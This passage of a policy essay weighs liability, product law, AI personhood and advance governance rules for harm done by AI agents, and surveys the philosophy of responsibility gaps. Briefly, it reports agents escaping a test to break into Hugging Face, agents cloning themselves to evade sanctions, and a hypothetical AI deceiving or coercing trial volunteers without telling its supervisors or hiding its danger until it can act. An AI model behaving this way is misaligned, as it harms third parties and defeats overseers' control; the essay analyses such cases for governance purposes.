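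The outcome of the nuisance claim is also uncertain. American courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond roads and rivers. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to deal with lead paint in older homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its opioid painkillers. Courts would have to extend the doctrine further to cover a risk to anyone whose computer is connected to the internet.

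### The excuse that the AI acted alone

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* would rule out Air Canada's argument, because it bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from blaming the AI's autonomy. The law began as a bill called AB 316. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on the bill, lists self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and home security among the areas where automated systems can make critical errors. The law firm Baker Botts traces the idea behind the law to a 1979 IBM principle that, since a computer can't be held accountable, the people behind it have to be.

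Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right. AB 316 creates no new right to sue, and defendants can still offer evidence about causation and about what they could have foreseen. They can also point to the fault of others, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California, OpenAI could not argue that the agents did it on their own, but it could still argue that nobody knew about the flaw in its supplier's software, or that some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed.

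Courts will find it hard to separate the argument AB 316 forbids from those it permits. The law bars defendants from arguing that "the agents acted on their own" but leaves room for them to argue that "we could not have foreseen what the agents would do," which describes much the same facts. Matthias's responsibility gap arises because people cannot foresee what a learning machine will do. AB 316 therefore closes only part of the gap, and judges will have to decide how much.

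### Harm that careful companies cause

Most claims over accidents rely on negligence, so they depend on what reasonable care would have required. American lawyers often explain this with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the reduction in the chance of harm, and L is the size of the loss.

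Suppose a test has a 10% chance of causing $50 million of damage, an expected loss of $5 million. A $1 million monitor would cut the chance to 2% and the expected loss by $4 million, so a company that leaves it out is negligent. A further $3 million safeguard would remove the remaining 2%, but that would prevent only $1 million of expected loss, so a reasonable company can do without it. If a company installs only the monitor and the damage still happens, it has not been negligent, and the victim bears the whole $50 million.

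Donald Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, writes in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk AI agents pose to third parties, AI companies and users have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework.

Someone suing for negligence over the July incident would have plenty of evidence in the missing monitors and the unheeded alarm, so the incident is not a good example of the problem. But if OpenAI carries out all its announced reforms and an agent still gets out next year through a flaw nobody knew about, the victim would probably get nothing under negligence, even though OpenAI chose to run the test and expected to benefit from it.

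The standard of reasonable care for companies that test AI agents is also unsettled. A court might look at what other developers do, and OpenAI could use its reply to Bonta to argue that if every major lab has trouble containing its agents, it was no more careless than the rest. American courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept it. In a well-known 1932 case, also decided by Hand, tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

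Courts also usually refuse to award negligence damages to people who have lost income but suffered no injury or property damage. After a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income, and in 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that they could not recover it in negligence. If AI agents shut down an online service that thousands of firms depend on, most of those firms might be in the same position.

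### Proving the cause

Causation looks fairly easy to prove for the July break-in, since stopping the tests would have prevented the attack. It will be harder to prove in other cases. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes a person giving a task to one agent, which then divides it among thousands of others. Nobody can easily reconstruct afterwards who or what made each decision, so it is difficult to say whose carelessness led to the harm.

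The company being sued usually holds the records that might answer this question. A state with subpoena powers says it has struggled to get them from OpenAI, and a small business would presumably have more trouble. It might not even know whom to sue. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first.

The chain of responsibility gets longer when one company's model runs inside another company's product. The developer can say that the customer gave the agent too much access, and the customer can say that the model behaved in a way the developer never mentioned. Rossini (2026) concludes in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

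### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability deals with the first of these problems, because it applies however careful the defendant was. Courts have long imposed it on unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. A contractor whose blasting cracks a neighbour's walls has to pay for the damage even if the crew did everything right.

In the example above, a strictly liable company would have to pay the $50 million in the 2% of cases where the harm occurs. It still would not buy the $3 million safeguard, which would save it only $1 million on average. But it would have to count that $1 million as part of the cost of the test, and so it might decide to run a smaller test or none at all. A negligence rule would not give a careful company this reason to reconsider the test.

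A plaintiff can claim both strict liability and negligence in the same lawsuit, and can still rely on one if the other fails. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused to users. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

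One argument against strict liability is that it could discourage useful work. For example, the public benefits from tests of how well AI models can hack, but a company that pays for every accident in these tests and gets little of that benefit may run too few of them. This worry seems strongest for research with wide benefits and weakest for products the company sells. A legislator could address part of it by making the tests compulsory, though that would be an advance rule.

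The European Union has assigned this kind of liability by statute. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court has to consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product, so the maker of Matthias's self-teaching lift could not escape liability simply because the lift had changed since it was installed.

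The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If a case is so technical that full proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Still, the directive would not have helped Hugging Face, even if the incident had happened in Europe a year later. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work. OpenAI had also not put its research models on the market. And a manufacturer can often escape liability by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect. Member states can restrict this defence, but where it still applies, liability again depends on what was foreseeable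 in the cases where AI does something new.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims by businesses as well as individuals. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused what its AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European business harmed by an AI agent therefore still depends on its own country's law of negligence.

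Legislators can assign liability without agreeing on a theory of blame, but they still have to agree on the rules, and in Europe this was slow. The Commission proposed both directives on the same day, but one took more than four years to come into effect and the other never did.

### Making the agent itself liable

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and three colleagues address cases where there is no company or owner to sue. They see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies confer for practical reasons, and they think it is a mistake to ask whether an AI really is a person. In their view, legislators can separate these rights and duties and use only the ones they need. An AI could hold money and be sued without having a vote, and without anyone deciding that it is conscious.

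Maritime law already does something like this. Because a ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies, the law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If no owner comes forward, a court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the claim. Nobody had to settle what a ship is before adopting the rule. Leibo and his colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's operating funds or order its core software to be "arrested".

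For agents that have an owner, the paper borrows an idea from Roman law. A Roman slave owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, which limited the owner's liability to the fund's value. The modern version would require AI agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage they might do. The paper finds it insufficient simply to require a responsible human or company behind every AI, partly because even a known owner may argue that it neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did.

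The paper acknowledges a weakness in its comparison with ships, which is that an agent under sanction, unlike a ship, may be able to clone itself and return with new credentials. It proposes registering agents and having the companies that provide the underlying models refuse service to agents without valid credentials. This might work, but the registration system has to exist before anyone can sue an agent, so the proposal depends on rules made in advance.

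Limited liability could also encourage owners to keep an agent's fund small and let the agent take large risks, since victims could claim only what is in the fund. The required capital would have to reflect the harm an agent could do, which is hard to estimate. The proposal makes most sense for agents that have no owner. Frontier developers should not be able to use it to shift their own liability onto their software.

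To tell these cases apart, Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can answer for them, much as medieval English law distinguished dogs from wolves. New York City's business chatbot, which told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, was a low-risk system with a clear owner, and the city should put its mistakes right. Systems that help hospitals decide which patients to treat first need closer regulation, but they also have owners. The wolves are dangerous systems that nobody controls or answers for. The July incident seems more like a dangerous dog getting out, because OpenAI owned the models and could shut them down. Farrar therefore seems wrong to present it as one version of the wolf scenario.

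### When the harm is larger than the company

So far the company has been able to pay. Strict liability, product liability and negligence all lose much of their force when it can't.

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. If a company's AI has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. But if the company could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt, its expected payment is only $100 million a year. The other $900 million falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if the government steps in.

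This affects which precautions a company has reason to buy. Suppose a safeguard costs $300 million a year and would halve the risk. It is worth buying for society, because it prevents $500 million of expected harm. Under strict liability it saves the company only $50 million, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it. A negligence rule gives the company a slightly stronger incentive. If the law counted the safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would free the company from liability and save it the full $100 million, but that is still much less than the safeguard costs.

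Real managers have reasons besides liability to avoid a catastrophe. They would lose their company and their reputations, and most presumably don't want to hurt anyone. But beyond $100 billion, liability adds nothing to what the company pays, however many more people it harms. And in the worst cases people worry about, there might be no working courts left to hear a claim.

The limit doesn't matter much for incidents like July's. Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing, a tiny share of what frontier developers spend. The UN panel had much bigger events in mind when it listed losses too large for a single firm among the difficulties with liability. Tucker and colleagues could fairly reply that most AI harm will be ordinary. That is a good reason to use liability law for ordinary harm, but it doesn't resolve how to handle losses that one firm can't pay for.

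### Weil's proposal

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed the best-known way to fix this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He would treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, so that strict liability applied. Since nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, he would make defendants pay some of the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases.

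Punitive damages are payments on top of compensation, and courts normally reserve them for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would allow them without malice or recklessness when an AI does harm that the company can pay for but could easily have done harm that it can't. One of his examples is an AI that runs a clinical trial and has trouble finding volunteers. Instead of telling its supervisors, it recruits people by deceiving or coercing them, and some of them fall ill. The injuries are limited, but the AI has shown that it is willing to deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable one might do far worse.

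For the company in the example above, the awards would have to make up the missing $900 million a year. Suppose smaller incidents that reveal the same danger happen about once every ten years and cause $50 million of damage each. A court would then have to add $9 billion to the compensation each time. The company can afford that, so the threat is credible. Its expected bill rises to about $1 billion a year (plus compensation for the smaller incidents), and the $300 million safeguard becomes worth buying, provided it also reduces the smaller incidents.

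Weil would also require companies to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. Insurance makes more money available to victims. It may also help prevent harm, because an insurer that could lose billions has a reason to inspect a company's precautions, and can raise the price or refuse cover if it finds them inadequate.

The scheme depends on smaller incidents coming first. If the first serious failure is the catastrophe, courts will have had no chance to award damages before it. It is mildly encouraging that 2026 has produced plenty of smaller incidents, and the break-in at Hugging Face is close to the kind of case Weil has in mind. But a more capable AI might behave well until it could do serious damage, leaving no warning.

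Even with a suitable case, the court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award in the example would fall from $9 billion to $900 million. If it were 1 in 100, the award would rise to $90 billion, nearly enough to bankrupt the company. The UN panel gave no estimate of how likely such outcomes are, and juries are unlikely to do better. Weil's defenders can answer that a rough estimate is better than the present figure of effectively zero. They have a point, and a regulator setting safety rules would have to make similar guesses. But a regulator can revise a rule when new evidence comes in, whereas a company that has paid $9 billion too much can't easily get it back.

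The American constitution is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be acceptable, and the award in the example is 180 times. In 2007 it added that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, but the awards Weil proposes are meant to reflect a danger to everyone else. Legislation authorising them might help, but it could not override the constitution.

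Very large awards would also give companies a reason to hide small incidents or settle them quietly. If Bonta is right that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 losses of control, companies may already be reluctant to publish, and a possible $9 billion penalty would likely make them more reluctant. Weil's system would therefore probably need a duty to report incidents. Companies might also spend their safety budgets on preventing whatever harms lead to lawsuits, even if those harms have little to do with catastrophe. Weil would make the award depend on how much the precautions that prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This is sensible, but it requires the court to estimate that reduction as well.

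Insurers would struggle to price this risk because they set prices from past losses, and there are none of this kind. In the example, the company would need $900 billion of cover to close the gap, far more than insurers are likely to offer a single firm. An insurer is also liable only up to its policy limit, so it has no more reason than the company to care about harm beyond that.

Unlike damages, compulsory insurance also has to be in place before an accident. A legislator who wants it must name in advance the companies that need cover, say which models or activities trigger the requirement, and set an amount for each.

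## The view that conduct should be governed now and responsibility settled later

Once a legislator has named the companies that need insurance, the law can give the same companies other duties, such as testing their models or reporting incidents. Supporters of the third position want governments to do this now and leave the question of blame for later. They rarely set out their reasoning in full, but most of them rely on something like this argument:

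1. Some AI systems can cause grave harm, whoever is to blame for it.
2. Nobody can repair some of these harms afterwards.
3. Some people and companies can take precautions against them, and a rule can require them to.
4. So being able to prevent the harm is enough to justify a duty to prevent it now.

The July break-in is weak evidence for the first step, because the damage was modest. The case for it rests more on what experts expect. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts over three rounds, letting them read each other's anonymous reasons and change their answers. One of the risks was an AI with dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, deception or weapons design. On average, the experts gave this a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as before, and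 12% if they took cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These figures are opinions about events that have never happened, but the argument would still work if the true chance were much lower.

The second step limits the argument to harm that cannot be repaired. Money can make up for a lost dataset but not for a death, and a company that has published a model's weights (the numbers in a trained model) cannot take them back. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) recommends testing before deployment, with options for rollback and shutdown, where the consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, and routine oversight and periodic review in other situations. Someone who accepts the argument can therefore still leave ordinary, repairable harm to the courts.

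The fourth step is too strong as stated. Better monitoring at Hugging Face might have stopped the July break-in sooner, but few people would say that the victim had a duty to prevent it. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) applies ideas from crime prevention to AI agents and assigns duties "to positions, not intentions". A regulator can ask whoever controls the system, its target or the setting to use that control, without deciding who is to blame. But the paper treats control as a reason to consider someone for a duty, not as proof that the duty exists. It also considers the party's resources, role and ability to foresee the danger.

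The argument works better with an extra condition, that whoever can prevent the harm also helps to create the risk. A regulator can usually establish this causal influence without settling blame. The condition protects victims and bystanders who merely happen to be able to help. It makes little difference to frontier developers, who clearly meet it.

Experts seem to agree on who should act. Saeri and colleagues also asked them to rate how responsible seven groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, defining responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. On a five-point scale, developers of general-purpose AI typically scored 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies, while the affected public mostly scored 2 or 3. The experts could agree on this without a theory of blame, though the combined rating does not show how much weight they gave to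 capability alone.

### Bengio and colleagues' early proposals

The best-known early statement of this position is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which 25 researchers first circulated in 2023. They wrote that the costs of being unprepared for AI's largest risks "far outweigh those of premature preparation". They offered no general theory of responsibility, but they wanted developers to be liable for harms that developers could reasonably foresee and prevent, including those that "foreseeably arise from deploying powerful AI systems whose behavior they cannot predict".

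That phrase is a good answer to Matthias. The maker of a learning machine may be unable to foresee a particular act, but it can foresee that an unpredictable machine with enough power will sometimes do damage. The maker can then take precautions or decide not to use the machine.

Many of their proposals would apply before any damage occurred. They wanted developers to report incidents, register key information about their models, protect whistleblowers and admit outside auditors from the start of a model's development. Developers would also have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Governments would be ready to license the most capable systems and halt their development. Some requirements would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities, so people who disagreed about how fast AI would advance could support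 the same law.

Governments have mostly adopted the proposals that give them information. CSIS, a Washington think tank, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary codes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that all nine call for developers to assess risks, reduce them and publish a safety framework. Most also include incident reporting and whistleblower protection, although New York dropped whistleblower protection from its law. The reporting duties may be weaker than they sound, because Lemieux and Abouzeid found that nearly all the agent incidents they studied appear to fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident. They leave the judgment of any particular incident to a separate legal analysis.

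Requirements for outside audits have been harder to establish in law. New York's legislature passed one, then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois kept one in the law it adopted in July 2026, but it doesn't take effect until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors there will check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, which is less than Bengio and colleagues wanted.

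Proposals to stop dangerous systems have made the least progress. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and CSIS found no such duty in the newer state bills. A federal order of June 2026 made government testing before release voluntary. In the same month, however, the government used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. To comply, Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The American government can therefore sometimes halt the use of a model, but it relies on a law written for trade and has published few rules about when it will do so.

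Bengio and colleagues also asked companies to make "if-then" commitments, promises to take specific safety measures if their models showed specific dangerous capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published policies of this kind. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain red lines. The institute campaigns for strict regulation, but the change still shows that a company can withdraw a voluntary duty when it becomes burdensome.

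### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Competition is the usual explanation for these retreats, and many of the companies' employees gave it publicly in July 2026. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models were behind the break-in. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and counts 1,224 signatories; the total soon passed 1,300. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Anca Dragan, one of Bengio's co-authors and head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

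The letter warns that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's Dean Ball, who signed, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

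The letter takes a mild form of the third position. Its signatories want the means of control to exist before anyone needs them, and it leaves aside who would be to blame if things went wrong. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, thinks the letter plays down the danger. He calls human security measures futile once AI systems start improving themselves in earnest. If he is right, the only precaution left in the third step of the argument is not to build such systems, which supports a ban instead of testing and reporting rules.

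The letter also shows a difficulty with basing duties on ability. Its signatories say that each company is under pressure not to slow down alone, and a company that did so would not slow its rivals. OpenAI could have stopped its own test run on 27 June without anyone else's agreement, so it is fair to give it a duty to stop runs like that one. But no single company can prevent the harm that might come from the race as a whole, so each has at most a duty to help build an arrangement that could.

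Those given such a duty can easily pass it to others. Five weeks after the employees turned to the government, five state legislators urged the labs to agree on a pacing framework that outsiders could verify. Their statement, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), said the labs had "the technical expertise and the moral responsibility" to deal with challenges "they have set in motion". This justification rests on both the labs' ability and their part in causing the challenges. The legislators did not see the framework as a replacement for government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

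### "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, try to break this deadlock by finding a first step that each company can take alone. They argue that people are mostly giving control away to AI rather than losing it, and that they do so one delegation at a time, in organisations where nobody is in a position to refuse.

They use "control" to mean that particular people or bodies can spot a serious problem, dispute the decision behind it, and stop or limit the action in time to change the outcome. Whoever has this power must also answer for failing to use it when they should. A warning or an audit is therefore not control unless someone can act on it. They distinguish this institutional control from technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor or stop the system. They deal only with the first, and admit that a named person cannot shut down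 a machine built to resist.

Its three questions are for anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested. An organisation that has never tested its stop can say so. This standard would rule out much of what companies now publish. The Future of Life Institute's longer report, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, says that companies' safety frameworks sometimes don't make clear who has the authority to make decisions.

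The first of the paper's three measures is to record every important decision before anyone acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision and, later, what happened. On 27 June, OpenAI would have had to write down who was letting the tests continue despite the alarm. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

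The second measure is a supervisor inside each lab with the power to halt certain actions, such as a very large training run or the use of agents outside a closed environment. A pooled fund would pay the supervisors so that no lab paid its own, and labs could not dismiss them. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the same access as its employees, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that access does not let an evaluator stop anything.

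Under the third measure, each lab would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review specified in advance. The comparison is only a warning sign, because a long review is not necessarily a good one. More importantly, the lab would also publish, in advance, a rule about which checks it must finish before it takes the next step. The paper's example of checking that lags behind is the two months OpenAI took to understand the warning signs of May.

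Labs would begin by publishing their answers, which the paper says one could do "next week" without anyone's permission. A contract would then give the supervisor real power to stop things, and a law would eventually bind companies that refused to sign. Only the first stage is supposed to happen now, and it is the weakest. A lab that publishes a line can later move it, as the retreat from the pause pledges suggests. The paper expects every lab to express support and much of what they publish to be impossible to check. (Three of its four authors also work on tools for this kind of decision review, as they disclose.)

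The proposal postpones only part of the question of responsibility. It makes a named person answer for each decision, which settles in advance who must explain it but leaves open who deserves blame and who pays. This division seems sensible, because a company can give someone the job of explaining a decision, but having that job doesn't make the person blameworthy.

### What the fifty mechanisms can show

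To support starting small, Rosenbacke and colleagues collect fifty older ways of letting someone say no or check a decision. These range from football referees and ship quarantine to bank stress tests and the cord that any worker on a Toyota line can pull to stop production. The researchers write that almost every one "began as one rule at one point", adopted by one party without waiting for the rest.

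The coding does not test that claim. Each entry has a name, a short description, a reference and tags showing which question or measure it illustrates. Fourteen entries bear on the first question, thirteen on the second and ten on the third, while eight illustrate the whole argument and five the need for publicity. No column records who started the mechanism, how many parties had to agree, or whether people were still arguing about responsibility at the time. Someone would need to know the last of these to decide whether governance has to wait.

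The choice of cases is a bigger problem. The paper uses well-known examples to illustrate its principles, so its list contains few rules that one party tried and everyone else ignored. Even if all fifty had started small, this would not show that small starts usually succeed. The paper calls the examples "purely illustrative" and says they are not evidence that the arrangements would work for AI.

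Some entries also fit the claim badly. The 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites needed two governments to agree, and an international committee wrote the Basel III rules on bank capital. The principle that a scientific claim must be open to disproof was never adopted as a rule on a particular date. Hammurabi's law, which put a builder to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner, punishes harm after it happens, so it fits better with the case for liability.

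Where one party did act alone, it was often a legislature. In 1966, Congress required American carmakers to recall dangerous cars, and the duty applied to the whole industry. A lab that publishes its own decision records places no duty on other labs. So even the entries that fit the claim often support early legislation more than voluntary first steps.

The list can still show that people in many fields have given someone the power to stop or check a decision, and that such arrangements can start out incomplete. A proper test would need a sample that included failures and a record of how each rule began and what happened next.

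### Whether duties would entrench the largest companies

Duties based on ability fall mainly on the most capable companies, which may be able to use them to their advantage. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture to AI. Stigler held that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and benefits from it. Compliance costs can also favor large companies, as *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) notes. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 2% of it, while one with $10 billion spends 0.1%.

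The current American laws largely avoid the cost problem by exempting smaller companies. California's main duties, for example, apply only to developers that exceed a compute threshold and have at least $500 million in annual revenue. Companies' influence over the rules is harder to deal with, and in New York it weakened the law. In Illinois, Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the lobbying against the audit requirement, perhaps because they took safety seriously or because they could afford auditors more easily than their rivals.

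The French developer Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, raises a version of this worry in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), objecting to a handful of companies deciding behind closed doors what is safe for everyone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues have no full answer for published models, because once the weights are public there is no single company where a supervisor could be placed.

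*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) suggests duties that grow with a system's importance, supervised trials for small developers, and a waiting period before regulators can take jobs in the industry. These would reduce the problem but not remove it. The other two positions have much the same problem, since strict liability with compulsory insurance also favours companies with money, and lobbyists would still try to shape a law based on a finished theory of responsibility.

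A difficulty specific to this position is that a company might avoid a duty by remaining unable to perform it. If only labs with good monitoring had to stop dangerous runs, a lab could save money by not installing it. The law can prevent this by basing the duty on the precautions a company could reasonably have acquired, rather than the ones it has.

### Whether a named person becomes a scapegoat

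Naming one person as responsible for each decision could give a company someone convenient to dismiss. Large failures usually involve many people, and a manager who approved a test may never have heard about the warning signs. Fear of blame can also lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients.

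Supporters of this view reply that a review should judge the decision, not its outcome. Reviewers would check whether the decision-maker disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered objections in writing. Someone who did all this and was unlucky could use the record in their defence. The record would also name the other people involved, so an investigator could tell if a warning had failed to reach the person in charge. The public would see the decision-maker's name, but only the supervisor would see the names of those who objected.

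The reply works only if the named person had the power to stop the action. An engineer whose advice others could ignore should not have to answer for the result. The company must also remain liable, or it could use the named person to protect itself. Even then, the public may want a culprit more than a careful review, and by the paper's own account, its safeguards reduce this problem but do not eliminate it.

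### Whether interim rules remove the pressure for an answer

A temporary arrangement might make a permanent one less likely. Once companies publish names and regulators receive reports, legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI and lose interest in who should pay or take the blame. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly predict that markets will treat the published answers as a sign that the problem is under control.

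The if-then commitments offer some evidence, because Bengio and colleagues meant them to serve until regulation was complete. Axios reports that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement. But the commitments did not stop California, New York and Illinois from passing laws. According to CSIS, bills that resembled existing industry practice tended to succeed, while the most demanding ones failed. The commitments may therefore have had more effect on how much the laws required than on whether they passed, although federal opposition to state AI laws could also explain why the laws require so little.

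There is also a philosophical reply. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that responsibility for a harm depends on the duties people had beforehand, and that those duties also set the scope of the responsibility. A lifeguard has to answer for a drowning because it happened on their shift. If the pool had never appointed a lifeguard, people could argue at length about which swimmer should have noticed. On this view, a government that assigns duties now is settling part of the question of responsibility.

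Harm can still happen when everyone has done their duty. For these cases, the paper proposes "strict moral answerability", which requires a person to answer for a harm even without being at fault. People who think that responsibility requires control will probably reject this, and victims would still need a rule about who pays. Interim duties therefore leave part of the question open, but withholding them to keep up pressure for an answer would be worthwhile only if the pressure were likely to produce one.

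## Whether waiting would settle who is responsible

Pressure for an answer is useful only if somebody can find one. In some disputes about AI, people know what happened but disagree about what makes anyone responsible, and in others they don't know what happened. There may also be cases where no answer could meet every demand people make of it, as a 2026 mathematical paper sets out to prove.

### What philosophers have settled since 2004

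Philosophers have argued about Matthias's responsibility gap for more than twenty years and still disagree about whether it exists. Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts them into those who doubt that there are gaps, those who accept gaps but aren't worried, and those who are worried.

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create a responsibility gap, and a Cambridge handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage. It argues that current AI systems bear no responsibility because they cannot govern themselves by norms, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate them. But it doesn't follow that people bear all the responsibility just because the systems bear none. Sparrow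 also thought that the machine could not bear responsibility, and this was part of his reason for thinking that nobody could.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs accepts that there may be responsibility gaps but doubts that they are a problem. Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that this makes no sense, because a responsibility gap is by definition something that ought to bother people. But Königs could drop the word "gap" and say that nobody is responsible for some accidents, and whether this matters would still be an open question. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, John Danaher even welcomes some gaps.

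Even Matthias and Sparrow accept that careless makers can be responsible for the harm their machines do. The dispute is mainly about harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care. On the evidence so far, the failure to stop OpenAI's tests in July falls mostly outside that dispute.

### An older disagreement

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the lack of progress to a 1962 essay by the philosopher Peter Strawson. Before Strawson, philosophers commonly assumed that it is right to hold people responsible because they already are responsible, for example because they have free will. Strawson argued the reverse, that people are responsible because others hold them responsible, through reactions such as resentment.

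The two views give different answers about Matthias's lift. On the older view, someone has to check whether the manufacturer had enough knowledge and control, and if it did not, the stranded executive's anger is misplaced. On Strawson's view, responsibility comes from reactions like that anger, provided they are fitting, so it is harder for a responsibility gap to arise. Oimann and Tollon closely examined seven recent authors and found none who combined Strawson's view with a belief in such gaps.

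Philosophers still disagree about which view is right. Small children would not become responsible for their actions if most people started blaming them, which is a problem for Strawson's view. His followers answer that a reaction also has to be fitting, but they have to explain what makes it fitting without simply appealing to control and knowledge again.

The argument about AI therefore depends partly on one that philosophers have been having for over sixty years. More facts about AI are unlikely to settle that older dispute. Oimann and Tollon deny that making AI systems transparent and tracing every cause to its effect would solve the problem. They hope that philosophers who notice the older dispute will at least stop talking past each other. This seems reasonable, but a legislator can't use it to estimate how long to wait.

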